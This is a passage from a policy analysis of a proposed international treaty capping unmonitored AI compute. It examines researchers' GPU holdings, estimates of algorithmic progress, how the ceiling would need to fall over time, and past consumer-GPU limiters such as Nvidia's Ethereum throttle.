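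Officials would also have most reason to watch this group. The switch by Hut 8 and HIVE shows that an owner can turn a mining business into an AI business, so exempting cards because they are used for mining today would make little sense.

### What academic researchers have

Individual AI researchers typically use very few chips. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that most could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no shared cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop PC, which total 0.6 H100-equivalents.

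Fifty volunteers recruited largely by word of mouth are a small sample, but larger studies agree. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper on large, general-purpose models. They also asked authors how many GPUs they had actually used. In 46 per cent of the 140 papers where a comparison was possible, the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out.

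Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at the leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median computing speed in 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations a second, equal to four A100s and 8 per cent of the ceiling. Only 11.7 per cent of papers that gave a number of GPUs used nine or more, and a group would need 17 H100s or 51 A100s to exceed the ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents.

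But the margin is shrinking. The same median was 91 trillion in 2020, so it rose almost fourteenfold in five years. At that rate, the typical paper would reach the ceiling around 2030, though a treaty that restricted chip sales might slow the increase.

These figures describe what one researcher or project uses, but the ceiling applies to all the hardware in a building. Universities keep most of their GPUs in shared clusters. The American workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes researchers who test ideas on a single GPU of their own and then move to "a handful" of shared servers with eight A100s each. It takes seven such servers to exceed the ceiling. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian institutions. At that ratio, an institution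 with 150 users would have 53 GPUs, enough to exceed the ceiling if they were all A100s.

The largest university clusters far exceed the ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents. The University of Texas has more than 5,000 GPUs, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025). A large share of academics therefore depend on a machine above the ceiling, although almost none would personally exceed it.

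### Which models a laboratory could train freely

The agreement requires no approval for training below 10²² FLOP. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long academics would need to train several models, including Pythia, on their own hardware. Pythia is a family of language models built to study how training works. Each Pythia model learned from about 300 billion word fragments, and as a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per weight per fragment.

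| Model | FLOP | Days on eight RTX 3090s | Days on eight A100s | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 7 × 10²⁰ | 19 | 6 | no |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 30 | 9 | no |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | 177 | 35 | no |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1,250 | 77 | yes |

The limit is close to the most computing that academics can manage anyway. Few would use eight A100s for 77 days, and only 17 per cent of those surveyed trained language or vision models from scratch, always with fewer than 1 billion weights. Between 70 and 80 per cent used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones. The image-recognition models in the study took about a week on eight A100s, which can do at most 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time.

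The agreement's definition of "training run" could make the limit tighter than it looks, because it includes large searches in which a developer trains a model repeatedly with different settings to find the best ones. Six complete runs of the 1-billion-weight Pythia add up to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. If officials counted them as a single run, even a modest comparison of training methods on small models would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

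Approval would also suit experimental work poorly, because a new technique would not yet be on the approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them. A company can plan for that over a long project, but a doctoral student with a conference deadline might choose a smaller experiment.

### Exemptions, and what compliance would cost

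The agreement permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, as long as the research doesn't advance general AI abilities. Officials could make exceptions to the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They could also presume approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in activities that the Director-General considers safe. The United States or China could veto either kind of exemption.

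None of this lifts the ceiling. A hospital group allowed to train its diagnostic model freely would still have to put a cluster of 17 H100s in a declared facility. Military and intelligence sites could negotiate less intrusive inspections to protect their secrets. The draft doesn't offer anything comparable to universities or small firms, although its clause on adjusting inspections to how likely a site is to be used for AI could cover a physics department.

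Hosting the start-up's three servers in a data centre would cost about $73,000 a year, a tenth of what their 24 H100s were worth at 2025 prices (about $744,000). The servers draw up to 31 kilowatts, and the estimate assumes a rate of roughly $200 per kilowatt a month, which is plausible for American data-centre space. The company would save the cost of cooling its own server room. It couldn't lawfully keep two servers and move the third to another office instead, because the agreement forbids splitting a covered cluster to escape the rules.

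Owning chips in someone else's building is still much cheaper than renting them. At September 2026 rates, renting twenty-four H100s continuously for a year would cost $690,000. Khandelwal and colleagues report that a server with eight A100s cost universities less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Of the academics they surveyed, 85 per cent had no money for cloud computing, so it matters a good deal that the agreement would let laboratories keep their chips and use them remotely.

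Delays may be worse than fees. The 14 days' notice for moving a chip seems to apply even to replacing a broken one, and officials would have to approve each move. The drafters also want AI chips kept apart from other computers where possible, but university clusters usually mix them. They concede that separation isn't strictly necessary and that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit.

### Does almost nobody lose, or does independent science?

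Defenders of the ceiling can point to the table of holdings. A gamer would need 38 of the best cards to exceed the limit, while a freelance animator has an eighth of the permitted computing power and the typical academic project has a twelfth. Businesses above the limit could mostly continue their work in a monitored building. The agreement would also restrict the leading companies much more than universities. It would cut the companies' largest training runs by a factor of about 500, while a professor with eight A100s could still do nearly everything in the Pythia table, so universities would be closer to the frontier than they have been for years.

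That would reverse a long trend. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), which cites Epoch AI's finding that none came from academia.

The opposing view is that the burden would fall on groups between large companies and hobbyists. A large company has lawyers and could leave its data centre where it is, and a hobbyist is below the ceiling. A regional university with seven servers would have to move them, register them and wait for permission to repair them. Access to computing is already uneven. In the United States, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and those universities are the ones with staff to handle inspectors.

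Small groups also do work that companies neglect. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model whose success people credited to its training objective. Three years after the model came out, controlled experiments showed that the objective deserved less credit. Such experiments require training many models that differ in one respect, which a strict count of repeated runs would discourage.

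The loss to science from having fewer chips is uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of all the computing power but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. This suggests that good work on language doesn't depend heavily on large clusters, although citations are an imperfect measure and researchers with few chips may have avoided questions that need many.

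The agreement's limits on research would probably restrict academics more than its limits on hardware. It restricts work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, whatever hardware the researcher uses. A professor could break that rule with a single gaming card, which is less than a fortieth of the chips that the ceiling allows. Countries would also have to stop people from publishing or teaching anything that officials ban outright. In the collection studied by Hao and colleagues, 47 per cent of papers were mainly about new algorithms. Many of those wouldn't come near the restricted area, but their authors would need to know where it begins.

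## Why the ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation, and each improvement weakens a limit on chips. If a dangerous model takes half as much computation next year, someone with half as many chips can train it in the same time. A ceiling that was just strict enough this year would then be twice as high as it should be.

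### The formula

The MIRI ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents (N) depends on the size of the forbidden training run (C), the speed of one H100 (s) and the two years that the run should take at least (T):

N = C / (s × T)

Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor g every year. After t years, a run of C / gᵗ achieves what C did at the start, so the ceiling must fall to:

N(t) = 16 / gᵗ

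Scher and colleagues assume that g is 3, and accept that the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink by the same factor each year. The ceiling would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. One RTX 4090 counts as a third of an H100, so the original ceiling equals 48 of them. The ceiling would therefore fall to a single RTX 4090 after log 48 / log 3, or 3.5 years. An owner could then keep one RTX 4090 unmonitored, but a second would bring both under monitoring.

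Gaming cards also get faster, so the falling ceiling would reach the newest card before it reaches an older one. Hernandez and Brown (2020) observe in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. If the speed of the best card grows by a factor h each year, the ceiling reaches the best card after log(16 / c) / log(g × h) years, where c is the best card's score at the start in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's best gaming card got about 28 per cent faster each year between 2020 and 2025, so h is 1.28. With the RTX 5090 as the starting card, c is 0.42.

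The table shows how many years the ceiling takes to fall to each level.

| Yearly factor g | One H100 | One RTX 4090 | Best gaming card then on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | never | never | 15 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 21 | 8 |
| 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

At g = 3, a research group with eight A100s would exceed the ceiling after 20 months, and an animator with four RTX PRO 6000s would exceed it after 23 months. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 at the start would exceed it after 3.3 years, and a PlayStation 5 Pro would exceed it about a year after that.

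These dates assume that the original ceiling had no safety margin. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, governments could leave the ceiling at 16 for about four years at g = 3 before the first cut. Nobody knows whether such a margin exists. The formula also leaves out memory. With the usual training methods, an RTX 4090 can hold only about 1.5 billion weights, so one card could easily produce a dangerous model only if the model were small and took little compute to train.

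### How researchers estimate g

The oldest of these estimates comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current AI boom, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

For language models, the usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model relating performance to computation and date, using data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post whose author helped produce several of these estimates, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 for this figure. The author concedes that the method is seriously flawed because it assumes every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated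 progress much slower, or faster.

The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since made large gains in later phases, for example by training models to reason at length before they answer. More recent estimates include some of those gains and are generally higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability. Their main method then assumes that

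ability = k × log₁₀(training computation) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from models that one company had trained in several sizes by similar methods, and then worked out b for the rest. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k). The result was about 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

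The range is wide because k is in the exponent. If k were a third smaller and Δb stayed the same, the answer would be about 15 instead of 6. The estimate of k depends on just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, the author listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The line's slope gives g for that level. The weighted average over all levels was about 60 and the median was 16. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

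Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to a reduction by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so the extra computation needed to run it offsets part of the saving in training.

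Estimates for individual levels of ability varied from 2× to 30,000× a year, which a critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The 30,000× figure arose partly because the first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of computation. About a week later, Anthropic released a comparable model that had probably needed far less, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold that week. Without Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average drops to 44× but the median stays at 16×. The critic still expected the method to overstate progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, but agreed that 3× was too low.

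Prices provide a rough check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of test performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 to algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. That figure is for running models, and training efficiency can improve at a different pace. Epoch AI's post gives a guess of 10 for training as a whole, with a range of 2 to 50, but describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy".

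### Which estimate suits a ceiling

MIRI's figure of 60 measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. Reproducing an ability is easier than developing it first, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance using 3 per cent of the training computation. But distillation doesn't produce abilities that the larger model lacks.

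The ceiling is meant to prevent an AI that nobody has built yet. As long as a treaty holds, an owner with a few chips has no superintelligence to copy, so a rate that depends on copying would lower the ceiling too fast. The rate of 60 would matter more if someone broke the treaty and published the resulting model. While the treaty holds, a factor between 2 and 10 a year seems a better guess, and the ceiling would then fall to the level of an RTX 4090 in about two to six years.

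A treaty would also change g. Most estimates come from years when companies spent more and more on chips and researchers, and a halt would reduce that spending. But AI systems that did research themselves could raise g sharply. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Epoch AI's author thinks that automated research would probably run short of computing power, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15 per cent. At that pace, the ceiling would fall to the level of one RTX 4090 in four months.

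### Gains that appear only in large training runs

A high g for large companies may not apply to someone with a few gaming cards. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main improvements of recent years and measured how much computation each improvement saved. In very small runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements they tested together cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with a typical 2012 network.

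One improvement, replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer used in today's language models, became more valuable as training runs grew. Extending the trend to runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.1 a year. Most of the saving came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

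For a determined owner of an RTX 4090, the rate of improvement would be close to a factor of 2 a year, and the ceiling would reach the card in five or six years. In a year at 40 per cent of its training speed, the card does about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth of the amount for which the researchers estimate a factor of 2.1 a year. The factor of 7.9 over eleven years is only 1.2 a year, and at that rate the ceiling would take about 21 years to reach the card. However, that figure comes from runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which are too small to matter here because an RTX 4090 does that much ordinary training in about six seconds.

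The lower figure leaves out improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Adding published estimates for better data and other techniques raises the total gain for the smallest runs to about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year. The higher figure for large runs is also uncertain, because the team extrapolated the trend to runs using more than 10,000 times as much computation as their largest experiments.

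If most of the gains appear in large runs, a cap on those runs would slow the improvement of algorithms, and the ceiling would not have to fall as fast. Gundlach and colleagues expect that restrictions on computing power could have this effect. They add that researchers confined to small runs might miss good ideas, because an improvement can look modest, or even harmful, until someone tries it on a larger model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer reduces the computing power needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50, and that some other improvements that help large models did nothing for small ones or made them worse.

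However, better training data may not need such scale. Epoch AI's author thinks that data accounts for much of the measured progress, and notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation. Small laboratories could still make that kind of progress under a cap.

### Training at home and running at home

Models that run on a gaming card have improved quickly. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a single RTX 5090 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In July 2025, LG released a model with 32 billion weights that scored 74 per cent. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it takes up 16 GB, half the card's memory. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for such tests, so the gap in everyday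 use may be longer.

Training such models at home is still impractical. Qwen3-30B-A3B also fits on a gaming card when compressed, but training it took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at 40 per cent of its peak training speed would need almost 400 years to do that much computation. Training a similar model would also need approval under the MIRI agreement.

An ownership ceiling does little to stop people from running even large models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each and fit on eleven RTX 5090s. Together, these cards equal 4.7 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the ceiling.

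This is harmless as long as every model in circulation is safe to run. If someone had already trained and released a dangerous one, a ceiling based on training time would no longer protect anyone. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then also have to control how models are run, using more invasive measures, and give this as a reason for stopping early. A treaty that came after such a release would therefore be much more likely to restrict gaming cards.

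### The argument from a narrow rule to home computers

Opponents of a compute cap sometimes argue that it can't stay limited to data centres. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some amount of computation is enough to train an AI that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Better algorithms keep reducing that amount.
3. Home computers keep getting faster, or at least don't get slower.
4. Eventually, one home computer will be enough.
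5. A rule meant to stop everyone from training such an AI must then cover home computers.

On this view, anyone who supports a ceiling of 16 H100s today is committed to monitoring PCs later.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if present trends continue, ordinary consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous" and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and consider such monitoring "not morally desirable" even if it worked. They therefore want to stop the trend in step 2.

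The fourth step doesn't follow from the two before it. The computation needed to train a capable model could shrink every year and still level off far above what a home computer can do, because training will always take some computation. Whether it levels off before home computers can do it depends on how little computation intelligence requires, and the only working example of human-level intelligence is the human brain.

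### What the brain suggests

Some researchers believe that human-level AI could eventually run on one consumer graphics card. They usually start from the brain's synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith worked roughly as follows:

- The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
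- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP.
- The total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough. An RTX 5090 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers, near the middle of the range, and two or three of them would reach about 10¹⁵.

Training on a single card looks less worrying, but training under the ceiling is a concern. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 20 years, which is below the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴. One RTX 5090 would need about 95 years to do that much ordinary training, even at full speed, while sixteen H100s would need 15 months. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 800 times as much computation as the brain does in those 20 years, so algorithms may have a lot of room to improve.

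There are strong reasons not to read these numbers as a forecast. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which nobody has. People have tried to imitate the brain's methods for decades without producing anything close to human ability. A child's brain also starts with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 20-year figure leaves out the computing needed to find that structure.

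Memory is another obstacle. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100,000 GB, about 3,000 times the RTX 5090's memory. An AI may not need a number for every synapse, since much of the brain controls the body and engineers might store knowledge more compactly. Still, a single card looks much less adequate when judged by its memory than by the number of operations it can perform.

The brain estimates suggest that step 4 is possible, but they don't show when it would happen. They are most worrying for people who expect a new method to replace today's language models, because progress from a sudden change of method would not follow a smooth yearly rate. Scher and colleagues list such a change among the risks to their agreement, since other methods might need far less computing power.

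### Restricting research

MIRI proposes keeping g low through the agreement's restrictions on research. Yudkowsky and Soares also call for a research ban, writing on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever".

The same formula shows how effective a ban would have to be. For the ceiling to stay at or above one RTX 4090 for t years, g can be at most 48^(1/t). That is 1.47 for a ten-year slowdown like the one in Plan A, and 1.14 for a 30-year halt, which Scher and colleagues consider possible. With a 30-year halt, algorithms could improve by at most 14 per cent a year, compared with the 200 per cent that the drafters take as the historical rate.

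A single discovery could use up most of that allowance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A comparable discovery would immediately lower the ceiling from 16 H100-equivalents to 2.2, the computing power of six RTX 4090s. Governments would have time to react to steady progress, but might not if it came in a jump.

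The drafters think a research ban could be enforced because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

People who favour limits on computing power disagree about whether this would be enough. Some believe that large advances need industrial-scale investment, so a ban on corporate research, backed by social disapproval, would hold for decades without much intrusion into private life. Others think a much more efficient method could come from theory and small experiments. In that case, governments would have to restrict what individuals study and publish. Nuclear research is the usual comparison, but it supports both sides. Governments have long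 kept weapons designs secret, while academics have been free to study lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment easier.

### Lowering the ceiling, or stopping faster chips

In a 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky proposed setting a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lowering it as training algorithms improved. Applying this ceiling to computer ownership would turn the formula into law. It would not require controlling ideas, but without another restriction, the ceiling would eventually fall low enough to cover home computers.

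Enforcement would get harder each time the ceiling was lowered. The drafters already think that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult to find, and a ceiling of one gaming card would require inspectors to check individual PCs for a second card. Each reduction would also put people who had bought their hardware legally over the limit. Unlike the American computer limit of the 1990s, this ceiling would fall while PCs got faster.

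The remaining option is to stop making faster chips, or at least faster consumer chips. By itself, this would gain little time unless algorithms improve slowly. At g = 3, the ceiling would fall to the level of the RTX 5090 after 3.3 years if no faster card came out. If cards kept improving, it would reach the best card on sale after 2.7 years. At g = 1.2, a freeze on hardware would extend the time from 8 years to 20.

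Stopping faster chips therefore works best alongside limits on research, and estimates in online debates of how much time remains reflect this. One participant expects it to take 10 to 15 years before people can match today's leading models on equipment too small to look like a data centre. Another thinks home computers could remain safe for more than a century, because governments that saw the danger coming could halt progress in both chips and algorithms.

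## Building graphics cards that cannot train AI

A government could require new cards to be fast at graphics but slow at AI, instead of stopping the sale of faster cards. Plan A includes redesigned consumer chips among its fallback measures. Apart from the cards Nvidia made for China, no gaming card on sale appears to follow a legal limit of this kind. But Nvidia has weakened its gaming cards for commercial reasons for years, which gives some evidence of how well such limits work.

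The table lists five possible limits and what each would cost people who use their cards for other things.

| Limit | Effect on AI training | Games | 3D rendering | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower matrix units | slower on every model | worse AI upscaling | slower noise removal | slower protein-shape prediction |
| Less memory | smaller models on each card | coarser textures | large scenes don't fit | coarser weather models |
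| No fast links | large models train slowly | none | little, unless cards share a scene | slower simulations across several cards |
| Firmware that detects AI | slower when detected | false alarms | false alarms | false alarms, mostly for unusual programs |
| Signed permits | stops when a permit runs out | renewals, perhaps online | may stop before a deadline | may interrupt a run of several weeks |

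### What Nvidia already holds back

Gaming cards are slow with 64-bit numbers because of how their chips are designed. HWCooling's *Blackwell*, an analysis of the RTX 50 series, explains that each block of the chip has 128 units for 32-bit numbers but only two for 64-bit ones. The card therefore does 64-bit work at one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed. That is enough to keep a program running and does not slow games, but it is too slow for serious simulation.

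This limit gave companies a reason to buy Nvidia's data-centre cards until AI changed what they needed. Neural networks use low-precision numbers, so customers began filling data centres with cheaper GeForce cards, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*. A legal limit aimed at today's AI could fail in the same way if researchers learned to train models with arithmetic that the limit didn't restrict.

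Nvidia's half-speed limit on ordinary training is aimed more directly at AI. It cuts the RTX 5090's speed on 16-bit numbers from 419 trillion operations a second to 209.5 trillion, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design but does not have this limit on 8-bit numbers, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Specs*. With 8-bit numbers and 32-bit totals, it is 2.4 times as fast as the gaming card, though it has only 11 per cent more cores. The RTX 3090 of 2020 also had an NVLink connector for fast links between cards, which Nvidia left out of the RTX 4090 and 5090.

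Nvidia also restricts gaming cards by contract. The Register (2018) reported that, around the start of 2018, Nvidia added a clause forbidding use in data centres to the licence for its GeForce driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*, Nvidia said it had not built the cards for data centres, but many customers suspected that it wanted them to buy similar, more expensive cards.

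The clause in Nvidia's licence made an exception for "blockchain processing", which includes cryptocurrency mining, but the February 2025 version has no such exception. Neither version defines a data centre, so a university with a rack of gaming cards in a cooled room can't be sure whether it complies. Both licences cover only the software, and a user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the driver and must destroy every copy. If IAPS is right about what Chinese organisations are doing, the ban hasn't kept gaming cards out of AI work there.

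Manufacturers' commercial interests partly align with regulators' goals. IAPS points out that manufacturers benefit when gaming cards are bad at large AI jobs, because businesses then buy more expensive products. It adds that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only chips that American companies could sell to Chinese AI developers.

### How far a redesign could slow training

Removing the matrix units from an RTX 5090 would only halve its top speed in ordinary training. The cores that render graphics can also do the multiplication and addition that training requires. They perform 104.8 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 209.5 trillion for the matrix units. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was trained on two gaming cards that had no matrix units. To slow training further, Nvidia would have to slow the graphics cores too, which would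 also slow games.

The card's TPP would also fall by half, from 6,704 to about 3,354, because the highest score would come from 32-bit arithmetic (104.8 × 32). An owner could then hold 75 such cards under the MIRI ceiling instead of 37.

Supporters of a redesign reply that it only has to make AI slow and expensive on a gaming card, not impossible. An H100 would be 9.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 stripped of its matrix units. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 945,000 of these cards. They would draw 543 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s, and would be impossible to hide.

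The argument is weaker for smaller projects. About 151 of the weakened cards would match the sixteen H100s that MIRI allows, and they would draw 87 kilowatts. That is far too much for a house, but a small factory could supply it.

Better algorithms would also erode the benefit of slower cards. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a card that is k times slower delays a forbidden run by log k / log g years. At g = 3, halving the speed delays the run by about seven and a half months, and a tenfold slowdown delays it by 2.1 years. At g = 1.2, the delays are 3.8 and 12.6 years. A redesign, like a freeze on hardware, is therefore much more useful if governments also slow research.

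Less memory would hamper large models more than small ones. A card with 12 GB could train a model with 750 million weights, compared with 2 billion on an RTX 5090. A model with 70 billion weights would need 94 of the 12 GB cards to fit, or 35 RTX 5090s. Among other uses, the limit would affect rendering most, since a scene that doesn't fit in the card's memory renders much more slowly. Molecular simulations usually need only a few gigabytes, so the limit would hardly affect them.

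A memory limit would do less to stop people from running finished models, because developers can compress them. Nvidia (2025) reported at the Hot Chips conference that the image generator FLUX.1-dev takes up 23.3 GB with 16-bit numbers but 9.9 GB with 4-bit ones, at what it calls comparable quality. The compressed version would fit on the 12 GB card.

Leaving out fast links between cards doesn't affect gamers, but it doesn't slow the training of small models much either. Suppose eight RTX 5090s in one computer train the same 1-billion-weight model as the fifty café PCs. At 40 per cent of their training speed, they calculate for nine seconds between updates. Each card then sends its 4 GB of corrections over PCI Express in less than a tenth of a second. The connection would double the training time only if it were so slow that loading 16 GB of game textures took 36 seconds. The lack of fast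 links matters far more for a model too large for one card, because the cards must then exchange results during every calculation.

### The Ethereum limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards bad at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum while leaving them good at everything else. Cryptocurrency miners were buying cards that gamers wanted, and most of them were mining Ethereum. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by around 50 per cent. The card went on sale a week later. Nvidia also launched a separate range of cards for miners, which had no display outputs and so were useless to gamers.

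An Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (its built-in software) prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. In mid-March, Nvidia mistakenly lifted the limit on some RTX 3060s with a driver for developers, then restored it with a later driver, Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports.

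In late May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes would be labelled "Lite Hash Rate" and that cards already sold would keep their full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* did not list the RTX 3090, then the top model, among the limited cards. By the middle of the year, 80 per cent of the GeForce cards Nvidia shipped had the limiter, according to DV Hardware's *NVIDIA sold fewer Crypto mining GPUs than expected*.

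The limiter failed in May 2022, a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that a mining-software company announced it had completely defeated the limiter on some cards. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, and Nvidia removed the limiter with a new driver in October. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that, in a test of the new driver, an RTX 3080 Ti mined a related currency more than a third faster.

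It is hard to tell whether the limiter helped gamers while it worked. Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. Its mining cards brought in $266 million in one quarter in mid-2021, when it had expected $400 million, and $24 million in the quarter that ended in January 2022, so miners evidently didn't switch to them for long. Graphics card prices fell in early 2022, but mining was also becoming less profitable, which would have lowered demand anyway.

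Nvidia only wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners, and a limiter that works for a year can do that. A treaty's limits would have to hold for as long as people keep their cards, and a single failure that could not be fixed could restore millions of them to full speed.

### Recognising AI instead of mining

AI training would be harder for firmware to recognise than mining. Every Ethereum miner ran the same published algorithm, and anyone who altered it would have got worthless results. AI developers, however, constantly change their network designs, and the matrix multiplication that all these networks rely on is also used in upscaling, noise removal and some physics programs.

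Training has a distinctive pattern, because the program works backwards through the network after each answer to correct the weights. But some graphics software does this too, such as Nvidia's Neural Radiance Cache, which trains a small network on the card during a game to estimate how light bounces around the scene. The firmware would therefore have to distinguish large training runs from small ones, and an owner might hide a large run by spreading it over many cards or several months.

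If few owners break the rules, even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 50 million people own gaming cards and 1,000 of them use their cards for forbidden training. If the firmware catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it will slow about 50,000 cards whose owners have done nothing wrong, and 98 per cent of its alarms will be false. A false alarm might make a gamer's picture stutter. A scientist with an unusual program could trigger one on every run and would need a way to appeal.

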